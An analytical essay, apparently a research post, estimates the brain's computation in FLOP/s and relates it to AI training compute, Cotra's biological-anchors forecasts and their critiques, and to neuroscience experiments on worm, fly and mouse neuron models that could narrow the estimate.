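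These counts cover only arithmetic. Storing one byte for each of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses takes 350 to 3,500 Rubin chips, even if a quarter of a chip can do the arithmetic. If a machine needs all those bytes and memory per chip also doubles every two years, a single chip won't have enough memory until about 2043 to 2050.

*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* argues that the brain's 100 trillion synapses hold at most about 100 billion bits of learned information that cannot be compressed further. That is 12.5 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a gaming graphics card. The essay estimates the brain's computing power at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and gives a 75 per cent chance that one high-end gaming PC from January 2023 could run a human-level AI at human speed. It defines "human-level" as able to do science as well as John von Neumann. The estimate assumes that somebody already knows how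 to build such an AI and has spent a few years making it efficient.

### The computation in a lifetime of learning

Running a trained system takes far less computation than training it. Carlsmith cites ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train. A human brain also needs years of experience before it can do an adult's work, so it is fairer to compare training with the computation a brain does as a person grows up. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so the total is about 10⁹ times the brain's FLOP/s.

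As of September 2025, the largest published estimate of the compute used to train an AI model was about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The last column shows how long the cluster of 200,000 H100s would take at full speed, which real training runs do not reach.

| Brain, FLOP/s | FLOP in 30 years | Lifetimes in the largest training run | Time on the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 50,000 | 50 seconds |
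| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 500 | 80 minutes |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 5 | 6 days |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 1/2,000 | 160 years |

If any of the first three figures is right, AI companies have already used more computation on one model than a person's brain performs in 30 years. If the figure is 10²¹, they would need 2,000 times as much, which would take about eight years at a growth rate of 2.5-fold a year.

A machine trained with more computation than a brain performs in a lifetime won't necessarily match a person's abilities, because current methods learn less from each experience. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a study of when transformative AI (TAI) might arrive, Cotra (2020) calculated that the language model GPT-3 trained on as much text as a person could read in about 100 lifetimes. She also calculated that AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, needed 10,000 lifetimes of experience.

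Evolution may explain part of the difference. Babies may start with a sense of what faces look like, how objects move and how languages work, which a model has to learn from data. The table leaves out the computation that evolution used to find those starting points. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* finds that the ratio of training computation to running computation is about seven orders of magnitude lower for brains than an extrapolation from language models would suggest, but offers no firm explanation.

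### How earlier forecasts turned out

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second and predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed, and strong AI would follow, by about 2010. Japan's Earth Simulator passed 10¹³ FLOP/s in 2002, eight years before Moravec's date, but human-level AI did not come with it. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, says that the hardware arrived in 2008, but that was the year a supercomputer first passed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on the standard benchmark.

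He later forecast that a $1,000 computer would reach 10¹⁴ instructions per second in the 2020s. By 2009 he thought that costs had been falling more slowly since 1990 and that closing the gap would take another 20 to 30 years. Graphics cards reached about that speed in the early 2020s, so his 2020s forecast was more accurate than his 2009 revision.

Kurzweil calculated in 2001 that a $1,000 computer would reach 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second in 2023. A $1,000 computer that year managed roughly 10¹⁴, about 200 times fewer. If that speed doubled every two years, it would reach Kurzweil's figure around 2038.

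Bostrom's 1998 paper estimated the brain's computing power at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He expected the fastest supercomputers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024, if Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors per chip) held. Supercomputers reached the two figures in 2005 and 2018. In 2008, he and Sandberg asked when $1 million would buy enough hardware to simulate the brain's spiking neurons, which they put at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. They got 2019 from the price trend for supercomputers and 2042 from the trend for ordinary computers. At the V100's price in 2020, $1 million bought about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, a hundredth of their estimate.

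| Forecast | Brain, operations per second | Machine | Forecast date for the hardware | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec (1988) | 10¹³ | supercomputer | about 2010 | 2002 |
| Moravec (1997) | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 computer | 2020s | early 2020s |
| Bostrom (1998), upper figure | 10¹⁷ | supercomputer | 2015 to 2024 | 2018 |
| Kurzweil (2001) | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $1,000 computer | 2023 | 200 times too slow in 2023 |
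| Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) | 10¹⁸ | $1 million of hardware | 2019 to 2042 | 100 times too slow in 2020 |

These forecasters predicted hardware quite well, especially supercomputers, but were weaker at predicting AI from hardware. If 10¹³ FLOP/s is enough to match a brain, the fastest computers have had enough since 2002 and the missing part was software. If the brain needs 10¹⁷, the hardware arrived only in 2018, shortly before language models became widely useful. The record fits both explanations. Grace noted in 2015 that confirming that hardware had passed the human level uneventfully would at least rule out the view that hardware is all that matters, but this requires knowing how much computing power matches a brain.

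### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra tried to fix the weak step by estimating the computation needed to train an AI as well as to run it. Her model estimates when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" system, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It compares six estimates of the training computation, called anchors, with a projection of how much computation developers will be able to afford.

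Three of the anchors treat the system as a large neural network. They start from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, based on Carlsmith's work, and raise it to 10¹⁶ on the assumption that engineers' designs are less efficient than evolution's. A typical network of that size would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. The training computation is then

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the FLOP needed to process one second of human experience, and P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of training examples, with α about 0.8. H, the effective horizon, is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network has made it better or worse. This might be a second for predicting the next word, or years for learning to run a company.

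Raising the brain figure tenfold makes both F and P in this formula ten times as large, P because a bigger network has more parameters. The number of examples then rises by a factor of 10^0.8, or 6.3, so training takes about 63 times as much computation. Cotra rounds this to about 100.

The other three anchors depend less on the brain figure. The lifetime anchor multiplies it by 10⁹ seconds and then adds about three orders of magnitude for the inefficiency of current methods. The genome anchor keeps F but sets the number of parameters at 750 million, the number of bytes in the human genome. The evolution anchor adds up the computation done by all nervous systems since the first neurons, treating the average ancestor as a worm performing 10⁴ FLOP/s. It doesn't use the human brain figure.

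| Anchor | Median training FLOP | Weight | Effect of a tenfold higher brain figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 10 times |
| Neural network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10³¹ | 20% | about 63 times |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 10 times |
| Neural network, horizon of minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | about 63 times |
| Neural network, horizon of hours to decades | 10³⁸ | 15% | about 63 times |
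| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | none |

The last 10 per cent covers the possibility that all six are too low. The medians span 13 orders of magnitude because of the choice of anchor and, among the neural network anchors, mainly because of the horizon, which Cotra called the biggest source of uncertainty. Doubt about the brain adds nothing to this spread, because every anchor that uses the brain figure has the same central value for it.

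Uncertainty about the brain's computing power instead widens the range around each median. For each of the three neural-network anchors, Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s gives a range of about seven orders of magnitude in training computation, which is as large as the gap between the shortest and longest horizons.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, summarises the result as a 10 per cent chance that transformative AI becomes affordable by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and about 78 per cent by 2100.

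### The growth rate mattered more

The Astral Codex Ten blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) argues that the model's structure held up well but its median date now looks about 20 years too late, mainly because Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress. Relying largely on a study of image classifiers, Cotra expected better algorithms to make training about 30 per cent more efficient each year, and said this part of the model had the least research behind it. In Epoch AI's later data, the gain was about 200 per cent a year. Because hardware and spending also grew faster than expected, "effective" computation, which counts both more FLOP and better use of them, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

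After ten years, those two rates give results that differ by a factor of more than 50,000. By comparison, raising the brain figure from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s multiplies the training computation by about 4,000, or by 10,000 with Cotra's rounding.

A simplified version of the model shows both effects. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020, and the middle neural-network anchor needs 3 × 10³⁴. The dates below assume that effective computation grows at a constant rate from 2020.

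| Brain, FLOP/s | Growth of 3.6-fold a year | Growth of 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 2034 | 2028 |
| 10¹⁵ | 2041 | 2031 |
| 10¹⁷ | 2047 | 2035 |
| 10²¹ | 2060 | 2042 |

Cotra's own median is later than 2041, partly because growth slows after 2025 in her full model. The later dates in the last column are probably too early for the same reason, since companies can't raise their spending several-fold every year for two decades. Astral Codex Ten reports a similar result from a more careful calculation. When John Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into a 2023 successor to Cotra's model, the estimate moved to 2030.

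The retrospective also found that using only the human-brain anchor, with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the estimate, because the very high and very low anchors roughly cancel.

### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Yudkowsky thinks that no refinement can make this kind of forecast work. In an essay written mostly as an invented dialogue with Moravec and others, he argues that the arrival of human-level AI depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Available computing power can be graphed quite well, but nobody can graph researchers' knowledge, and the third factor is almost unknown. The brain provides one data point, which is how much computing power evolution needed using methods unlike any engineer's.

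He explains why that data point doesn't help by comparing computation with energy. The brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast human-level AI for the year in which engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy so differently that the comparison is useless, and he expects the same to be true of computation. A chip can perform billions of steps in sequence each second, while a neuron fires at most a few hundred times, so a programmer may find methods that a brain could never use.

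He also argues that such forecasts are likely to put the date too late. As knowledge accumulates, people find more efficient ways to build an AI, often ones that nobody could have described earlier. He doubts that a steady rate of algorithmic improvement can represent this. If methods improved only twofold every two or three years, researchers using the techniques of 2006 should have been able to match AlphaGo, the program that beat professional Go players a decade later, with 8 to 16 times its computing power, which he finds absurd. He also cites "Platt's law", a half-serious rule that forecasters always put strong AI 30 years away, as Cotra did in 2020.

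Platt's law is the weakest part of the case. Moravec's 1988 forecast and Kurzweil's 2001 forecast both gave dates 22 years ahead, but a forecast isn't wrong merely because it resembles others.

The main reply to the other criticisms is that the model puts a limit on how late AI will arrive rather than predicting the date. Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends it this way while accepting most of the criticisms of its details. If training one enormous network would work, AI should arrive by the time somebody can afford to do it, and a cheaper method would only bring the date forward. Unknown routes to AI would then make the model's date too late, which is the error Yudkowsky expected. He answers that nobody knows whether the enormous network would work at all, and if it wouldn't, the model sets no limit.

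Events since then have supported each side on different points. AI has kept improving roughly in line with effective computation, and according to Astral Codex Ten, no change of method since 2020 has been big enough to count as the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected. That weakens the comparison with energy, because more training computation has reliably made AI more capable, while supplying a computer with more watts does not reliably do so. It supports using computation to measure progress, but is little evidence of whether the brain marks the right point on the scale.

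Yudkowsky correctly predicted that the estimate would be too late and that algorithms would improve faster than the model assumed. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), he had given few dates of his own, though he had offered even odds on 2030 in a bet that was not entirely serious. He was less accurate about which methods would succeed. He gave networks that divide their work among smaller "experts" as an example of a possible advance, but did not expect the idea to achieve much. Many leading models now use this design, with only some of their parameters active for each word.

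### What forecasters use in 2026

Forecasters can now measure AI systems directly, so they depend less on comparisons with the brain. One common measure, from the research organisation METR, is the time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that a model completes with about 50% success. In 2020 Cotra had to guess which horizon would matter. By 2026, Astral Codex Ten could report that AI systems had passed tasks that take people seconds, were moving through those that take hours, and had nearly reached those that take a day.

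Forecasts from time horizons use the same formula as a parity date, with working time in place of FLOP/s. The AI Futures team, a forecasting group, guessed that AI would start to seriously speed up its own development when its horizon reached a few weeks to a few months. Suppose that means 80 to 500 working hours and that the current horizon is eight hours. The target is then 3.3 to 6 doublings away. That would take 13 to 24 months if the horizon doubles every four months, or 20 to 36 months if it doubles every six.

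Uncertainty about the exact target therefore shifts the date by about a year, much less than the decades by which uncertainty about the brain figure can shift a parity date. But the calculation assumes that success on test tasks carries over to real work. Astral Codex Ten warns that the horizon that matters may correspond to a very different number on METR's graph.

Other forecasters start from how much AI speeds up programming and research, since that determines how soon AI could accelerate its own progress. AI companies' revenue growth is another guide because it reflects what customers will pay for, which test scores may not. But it also depends on prices and how quickly businesses adopt new tools.

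The brain figure is still useful for estimating how much hardware a human-level AI would need to run, which none of these measures shows. If each system needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a cluster of 200,000 H100s could run 200,000 of them at human speed, ignoring memory, but if each needs 10²¹, the cluster couldn't run even one. The number of copies affects how quickly AI could change the economy or speed up research.

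The figure also matters for regulation, because governments can watch a few large data centres much more easily than millions of home computers. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* reports that in early 2023 the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was that a human-level AI would need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration. That is about the 16-bit speed of one rack of 72 Rubin chips. The essay's own figure is 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is 3,000 times lower and within the range of a gaming PC. If that figure is right, limits on large data centres would be a poor way to control who runs such an AI.

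## Measurements that would narrow the ratio

In Carlsmith's synaptic estimate, the ranges cover one order of magnitude for the number of synapses, one for their average firing rate and two for the FLOP per synaptic event. To see which is most worth measuring, suppose that each true value is equally likely to lie anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, and that the three are independent. On that scale the product becomes a sum. A quantity spread evenly over a range of width w has a variance of w²/12, and the variances of independent quantities add, so the standard deviation of the total is

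√((1² + 1² + 2²) / 12) = 0.71 orders of magnitude

or a factor of about five. Leaving out one term shows how much uncertainty would remain if somebody measured that quantity exactly. The last column converts it to years of parity date, assuming that computers double in speed every two years.

| Quantity measured exactly | Standard deviation left, in orders of magnitude | As a factor | In years |
|---|---|---|---|
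| None | 0.71 | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| Synapse count | 0.65 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Firing rate | 0.65 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Both synapse count and firing rate | 0.58 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| FLOP per event | 0.41 | 2.6 | 2.7 |

Knowing the FLOP per event would help more than perfect counts of both synapses and spikes. Even this comparison probably overstates the value of the counts, because the brain's energy supply already limits their product.

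The calculation's biggest omission is the chance that its model of the neuron is wrong. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the brain's tasks depend on detail inside the neuron that multiplies the total by 1,000, or three orders of magnitude. That adds 0.2 × 0.8 × 3² = 1.44 to a variance of 0.5, raising the standard deviation from 0.71 to 1.4 orders of magnitude. Measuring the FLOP per event would then reduce the standard deviation only to 1.3, while finding out which model is right would bring it back to 0.71. Even a 5 per cent chance adds 0.43 to the variance, more than the 0.33 that comes from the FLOP per event. The most useful experiments therefore test how simple a model of a neuron can be.

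### The worm

One such test is to build a nervous system out of simple model neurons, connect them according to a real wiring map, and see whether it behaves like the animal. *C. elegans*, with its 302 neurons, looks like the easiest case. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) counts about ten maps of the worm's brain from different individuals. Yet the OpenWorm project, which began in 2011, can reproduce only basic crawling, not learning or movement towards chemicals. Researchers have electrical recordings for only a few of the worm's ion channels, so modellers must infer the rest from other animals.

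A newer model, BAAIWorm, simulates 136 of the worm's neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and its simulated body zigzags towards an attractive chemical. The correlations between its neurons closely match recordings from real worms, but the match is not a prediction, because the programmers adjusted the synapses to reproduce the recorded activity.

Other worm models do predict data they weren't fitted to. Simeon and colleagues trained artificial networks on the first half of recordings from 284 worms and tested them on the second half, where they predicted activity for up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues report that reaching two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) describes a model that predicted a worm's movements from a neural recording withheld from its training.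 But neither approach simulates how one neuron drives another, so their success doesn't show how much computation a neuron needs. Simeon's networks are general-purpose, and the movement model treats the neurons as independent of one another once the worm's behaviour is known.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured the connections directly in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They used light to activate neurons and watched the others respond, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals differed from what the anatomy predicts, and experiments on mutant worms traced part of the difference to chemicals released outside synapses. Modellers can now check their work against these measurements, and *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* does so for the neurons that control crawling. Some models still leave out such chemicals,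 including the one in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*.

The finding weakens Carlsmith's argument that chemical signals outside the synapse add little computation because they are slow. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, some of the worm's neuropeptides act within seconds, though that is still slow compared with a spike, which takes milliseconds. The worm's genome encodes over 300 neuropeptides. A program that tracked 300 of them separately at every human neuron, ten times a second, would make 3,000 updates per neuron per second. Carlsmith's ranges imply between about 120 and 12,000 synaptic events per neuron per second, so these updates would raise low estimates a lot and high ones only slightly.

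### The fruit fly

The fruit fly is a better test of simple neuron models, because researchers can activate one cell type at a time in a living fly and compare the result with a simulation. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated 127,400 neurons of the fly's brain as identical integrate-and-fire units without dendrites. The number of synapses in the wiring map sets the strength of each connection, and the only free parameter is how far one synapse shifts the receiving cell's voltage. At 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron, the firing decisions of the whole model take about 10⁹ FLOP/s.

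The team tested the model mainly on feeding, in which a fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis. In one experiment they used light to activate 106 cell types, one type at a time. The model predicted that 11 would trigger extension, and ten did. Of the 95 that it predicted would not, four did. The model was therefore right for 101 cell types, only nine more than if it had predicted "no" every time. Across all 164 testable predictions, 91 per cent agreed with the experiments, or 84 per cent excluding this experiment.

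Some of these findings were new. Earlier work had suggested that one class of taste neuron attracts flies, but the model predicted that it would suppress feeding, and experiments confirmed this. The wiring also mattered. Sugar neurons triggered the main feeding motor neuron in all 100 simulations with the correct connection strengths, but in only one of 100 when the strengths were shuffled.

Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting a resting cell has no effect, and the model misjudged some inhibitory neurons. It also failed on a cell type that appears to work through neuropeptides. Shiu and colleagues don't expect its exact firing rates to be accurate. Their results support using a very simple neuron model to predict which cells respond, but not when they fire.

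Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, kept the same settings in a model of 172,433 neurons that includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. They wrote down what would count as success before testing 15 pathways with known functions, and seven passed. One of the other eight starts the fly's escape jump and depends partly on gap junctions, which the map doesn't show. When the team stood in for them by adding a connection equivalent to 104 synapses on each side, the signal got through.

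They then put the network in a simulated body and let it search for the sources of smells among obstacles. It reached 95 per cent of them. A rewired network, in which each neuron kept the same number of connections and the same balance of excitation and inhibition, reached 18 per cent, and a random walk reached 7 per cent. Nobody had trained the network for this task, but the researchers wrote the rules that turn motor neuron activity into walking. Under those rules, stronger activity on one side turns the simulated fly away from that side, while a real fly turns towards it. A smell also activated 68 per cent of the memory-centre cells that should respond sparsely, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in living flies. Cutting one class of synapse to 15 per cent of its strength corrected this.

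Hand-written rules can produce much of the behavior in such demonstrations. IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* describes a developer who used a new map of a male fly's nervous system, with over 166,000 neurons, to control the video game Doom. He chose which cells would stand for moving, turning and shooting, so the game doesn't test whether the neurons are realistic.

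### The mouse

Many of the mouse's cortical neurons have large dendrites with NMDA receptors, which are the main reason estimates for human neurons differ so much. The best data come from the MICrONS project, which mapped part of the mouse's visual cortex. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) reports that the map contains more than 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses, with recordings from about 75,000 neurons. For about 12,000 neurons, researchers have both the wiring and the activity, so they can fit a model to the responses to some images and test it on others. But the recordings are too slow to show every spike, and the map covers only about 0.2 per cent of the brain, so many inputs to the mapped neurons come from cells outside the map.

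Simulations of the mouse brain are much larger than this map. The University of Electro-Communications (2025) describes a model of the whole mouse cortex, developed with the Allen Institute in Seattle, that has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 regions. The model represents each neuron as a tree of several compartments and ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. Simulating one second of activity took about 32 seconds, according to the blog post *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025).

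GeekWire gives Fugaku's speed as more than 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. If the program had kept the whole machine busy for 32 seconds, it would have used about 10¹⁹ operations, or 1.4 trillion per neuron. At that rate a human brain would need 10²³ FLOP/s, 100 times the highest of the main estimates. But this is an upper limit on what the program used, since large simulations rarely run at a machine's full speed. It also doesn't measure what a cortex needs. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes the simulated cortex as being in a resting state, so it had no task on which its performance could be judged. Anton Arkhipov, one of the project's leaders, called the run "a technical milestone", which seems fair.

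Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes 0.3 million FLOP/s with a one-compartment model and 4 million with a five-compartment model. Applying these figures to the 86 billion neurons in a human brain gives 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Because the two estimates differ by a factor of 13, testing how many compartments a neuron needs could narrow the ratio more than an exact count of synapses would.

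A map of the whole mouse brain would provide that synapse count for one mammal. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* reports that in 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research funder, expected such a map to take up to 17 years and cost at least $7 billion, mostly for people to correct tracing errors. According to the article, five years and $100 million might now be enough, because microscopy has improved and software can correct its own tracing. The map would help narrow the ratio mainly by giving researchers a basis for testing models of neurons, since the synapse count adds little to the total uncertainty.

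### Removing detail until the model fails

Once a model can do a task, researchers can remove one biological detail at a time and see when it stops working. The simplest version that still works shows how much computation is enough for that task. In a similar test on the worm model BAAIWorm, removing the neurons' branches, or the connections between neurons, disrupted activity across the network and impaired forward movement. If even a worm's neurons need their branches, that would be evidence against models that give each cell a single voltage.

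However, a simplified model can also fail because its other settings were chosen to work with the detail that was removed. Suppose a detailed model and a simplified one each score 0.9 at half of their settings and 0.6 at the other half, independently of each other. A researcher who keeps only the settings at which the detailed model scores 0.9 will find that the simplified one averages 0.75 there. The detail will seem to add 0.15 to the score, although it contributes nothing.

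Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, shows how much the choice of model settings can matter when researchers compare real wiring with shuffled wiring. In a model of the fly's memory centre, one part of the real wiring was more accurate than a shuffled version by 0.09, even when each had its own best settings. When Liu allowed only settings that agreed with measurements from living flies, the shuffled version was more accurate by 0.09. With the mix of active cells that brain imaging suggests, the real wiring failed to learn, which Liu attributes to the model rather than the fly. Other results held in every version of the test, including the importance of the real wiring in the circuit that tracks which way the fly is facing.

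Brief retraining may not make the comparison fair either. In a model of the fly's visual system, Liu compared a mirror image of the real wiring with a scrambled version. The mirror image can perform almost as well as the original with suitable settings, but with the original's settings it did worse than the scrambled version in all 50 networks tested. Retraining for ten times as long as in the standard test didn't change the ranking.

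A good test of dendrites would therefore tune the simple and detailed models with equal effort, keep both within the ranges physiologists have measured, and compare them on conditions that neither was tuned on. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with worms, fruit flies and young zebrafish, in which researchers could measure wiring, activity and chemistry in the same individuals. The results might not apply to people, since many of a worm's neurons don't fire spikes and insect neurons may depend less on their dendrites.

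### Testing one whole neuron

Researchers could also test a single mammalian neuron much more thoroughly. The ideal experiment would activate all of its synapses in controlled patterns, record its output, and compare how well models predict its responses to patterns that weren't used to fit them. It would use a real cell instead of the simulated one that Beniaguev and colleagues used. If a model with a single voltage predicted the output as well as the cell's own variability allows, the case for the highest estimates would be much weaker.

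No current method comes close to making the measurements needed. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that electrodes can follow a cell's voltage to the millisecond but reach only a few cells at once, while optical methods cover many cells but are usually too slow to catch every spike. In 2023, Haspel and colleagues proposed measuring how the output of every neuron in the worm depends on its inputs. They expect this to take thousands of hours of experiments.

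Even with perfect equipment, learning a neuron's rules from its spikes takes a long time. A cell that fires once a second produces 3,600 spikes an hour, or about 36,000 bits if each spike carries ten. A neuron with 1,000 synapses has 499,500 pairs of them. Finding out whether each pair interacts, at one bit per pair, would take at least 14 hours of recording, and testing groups of three or more would take far longer. If synapses on the same branch behave alike, the problem becomes manageable, because ten branches have only 45 pairs. Recording the voltage between spikes would also provide much more data.

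The choice of patterns also matters, because patterns recorded from a living brain would reflect what the brain's tasks require better than random ones. If the simple model failed on random patterns but succeeded on natural ones, the ratio for neuron imitation would go up while the ratio for task performance stayed low.

### Why more data may not be enough

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried standard neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, the chip in Carlsmith's Donkey Kong example. They had better data than any neuroscientist, including a complete wiring map and the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment while the chip started up three video games.

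Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling some of the rest stopped only one game, which could suggest that those transistors were specific to Donkey Kong, for example, but they belong to general-purpose circuits such as adders. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last point drawn on the screen, but none of them directly controlled it. Another method picked out the chip's clock signal. None of the methods revealed how the chip fetches instructions, stores numbers and adds them.

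Even so, the wiring map and the known behaviour of a transistor were enough to simulate the chip accurately. Equally complete data for a brain, including how each neuron responds to its inputs, would show an amount of computation that is enough, but not how much less might also be enough. For example, an instruction on the 6502 takes at least two clock steps, so a program that updates every transistor at each step makes at least 7,000 updates per instruction. Someone who knows that the instruction adds two numbers can replace all those updates with one addition.

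Jonas and Kording accept that a brain is not a processor, and that disabling transistors would have revealed more if the chip had repeated a single operation. Researchers can also reduce the computation without understanding the system. Spieler and colleagues did this for a rat neuron by training a better-designed model to imitate it. The same approach might work for a whole circuit if researchers could check that the smaller model still did the circuit's job.

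### Replacing neurons with a device

Jonas and Kording suggest replacing part of the brain with a synthetic component as one such check. This would also measure the ratio directly. If a device running at 10⁹ FLOP/s took over the work of 100,000 neurons, then 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron would be enough for that work. The same rate for all 86 billion neurons gives a total of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

Sheila Nirenberg and Chethan Pandarinath built a device of this kind for blind mice in 2012. An encoder calculated the spikes that healthy ganglion cells would produce in response to an image. The mice's ganglion cells had been genetically modified to respond to light, so pulses of light could make them fire in the same pattern. The cells' responses were close to normal, and the mice could follow moving patterns. For each cell, the encoder took a weighted sum of the recent image and applied a nonlinear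 function, which takes much less computation than the deep networks fitted to the retina. This favours the lower estimates for the retina, although following a moving pattern is only a small part of vision.

Song and colleagues' model of the rat hippocampus also led to a device that uses electrodes to deliver the spike pattern the model predicts. In a 2018 trial on people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains, stimulation based on the model improved memory scores by about 35 per cent. But the device supplemented the patients' own hippocampal neurons rather than replacing them, so the ratio can't be calculated from this result.

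Most retinal implants are no better as tests. Ho, Shmakov and Palanker (2020) report in *Decoding network-mediated retinal response to electrical stimulation* that patients with the PRIMA implant could read letters as small as about 1.25 times the minimum size its pixels can show, though more slowly than healthy people who saw similarly coarse images. PRIMA replaces the light receptors and leaves the processing to the surviving retina, so its success provides little evidence of how much computation that processing takes.

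An implant that stimulates the ganglion cells directly has to do the processing itself. *Precise control of neural activity using dynamically optimized electrical stimulation* says that progress towards natural vision with such implants has slowed, probably in part because the electrodes activate many types of cell at once. *An actor-model framework for visual sensory encoding* adds that implants usually have several orders of magnitude fewer electrodes than there are sensory neurons. An implant that works therefore shows that its computation is enough for the task, but a failure doesn't show that the computation was insufficient, because poor electrodes may have caused it.

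### How possible results would move the ratio

The table starts from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain, assuming about 3 × 10¹⁴ synapses, 0.3 spikes per second and 10 FLOP per synaptic event. This is about 12,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or 6 million gate operations per second if the arithmetic is 16-bit.

| Possible result | What it would settle | Effect on the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The human brain has only 10¹⁴ synapses | Synapse count | Down threefold |
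| Neurons average one spike per second, including the quiet ones | Firing rate | Up threefold |
| Adding one weight is enough for each arriving spike | FLOP per event | Down tenfold |
| Fly models with simple neurons keep predicting new behaviour | Model of the neuron | Slightly down, since human neurons may differ |
| Tasks fail without about ten separate branches per neuron, even after retuning | Model of the neuron | Up about tenfold |
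| A single-voltage model predicts a real neuron's spikes from all its synapses | Model of the neuron | Little change in the middle estimate, but the highest ones become unlikely |
| Only a model like that of Spieler and colleagues can predict those spikes | Model of the neuron | Up about 4,000-fold for neuron imitation, perhaps much less for task performance |
| Gap junctions or diffusing chemicals need frequent updates at every neuron | Signals outside the synapse | Up, most of all for low estimates |
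| A device using 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron replaces a brain region | Computation that is enough for that region's tasks | Down about tenfold for that region |
| A replacement device fails | Nothing, unless the electrodes are good enough | Little change |
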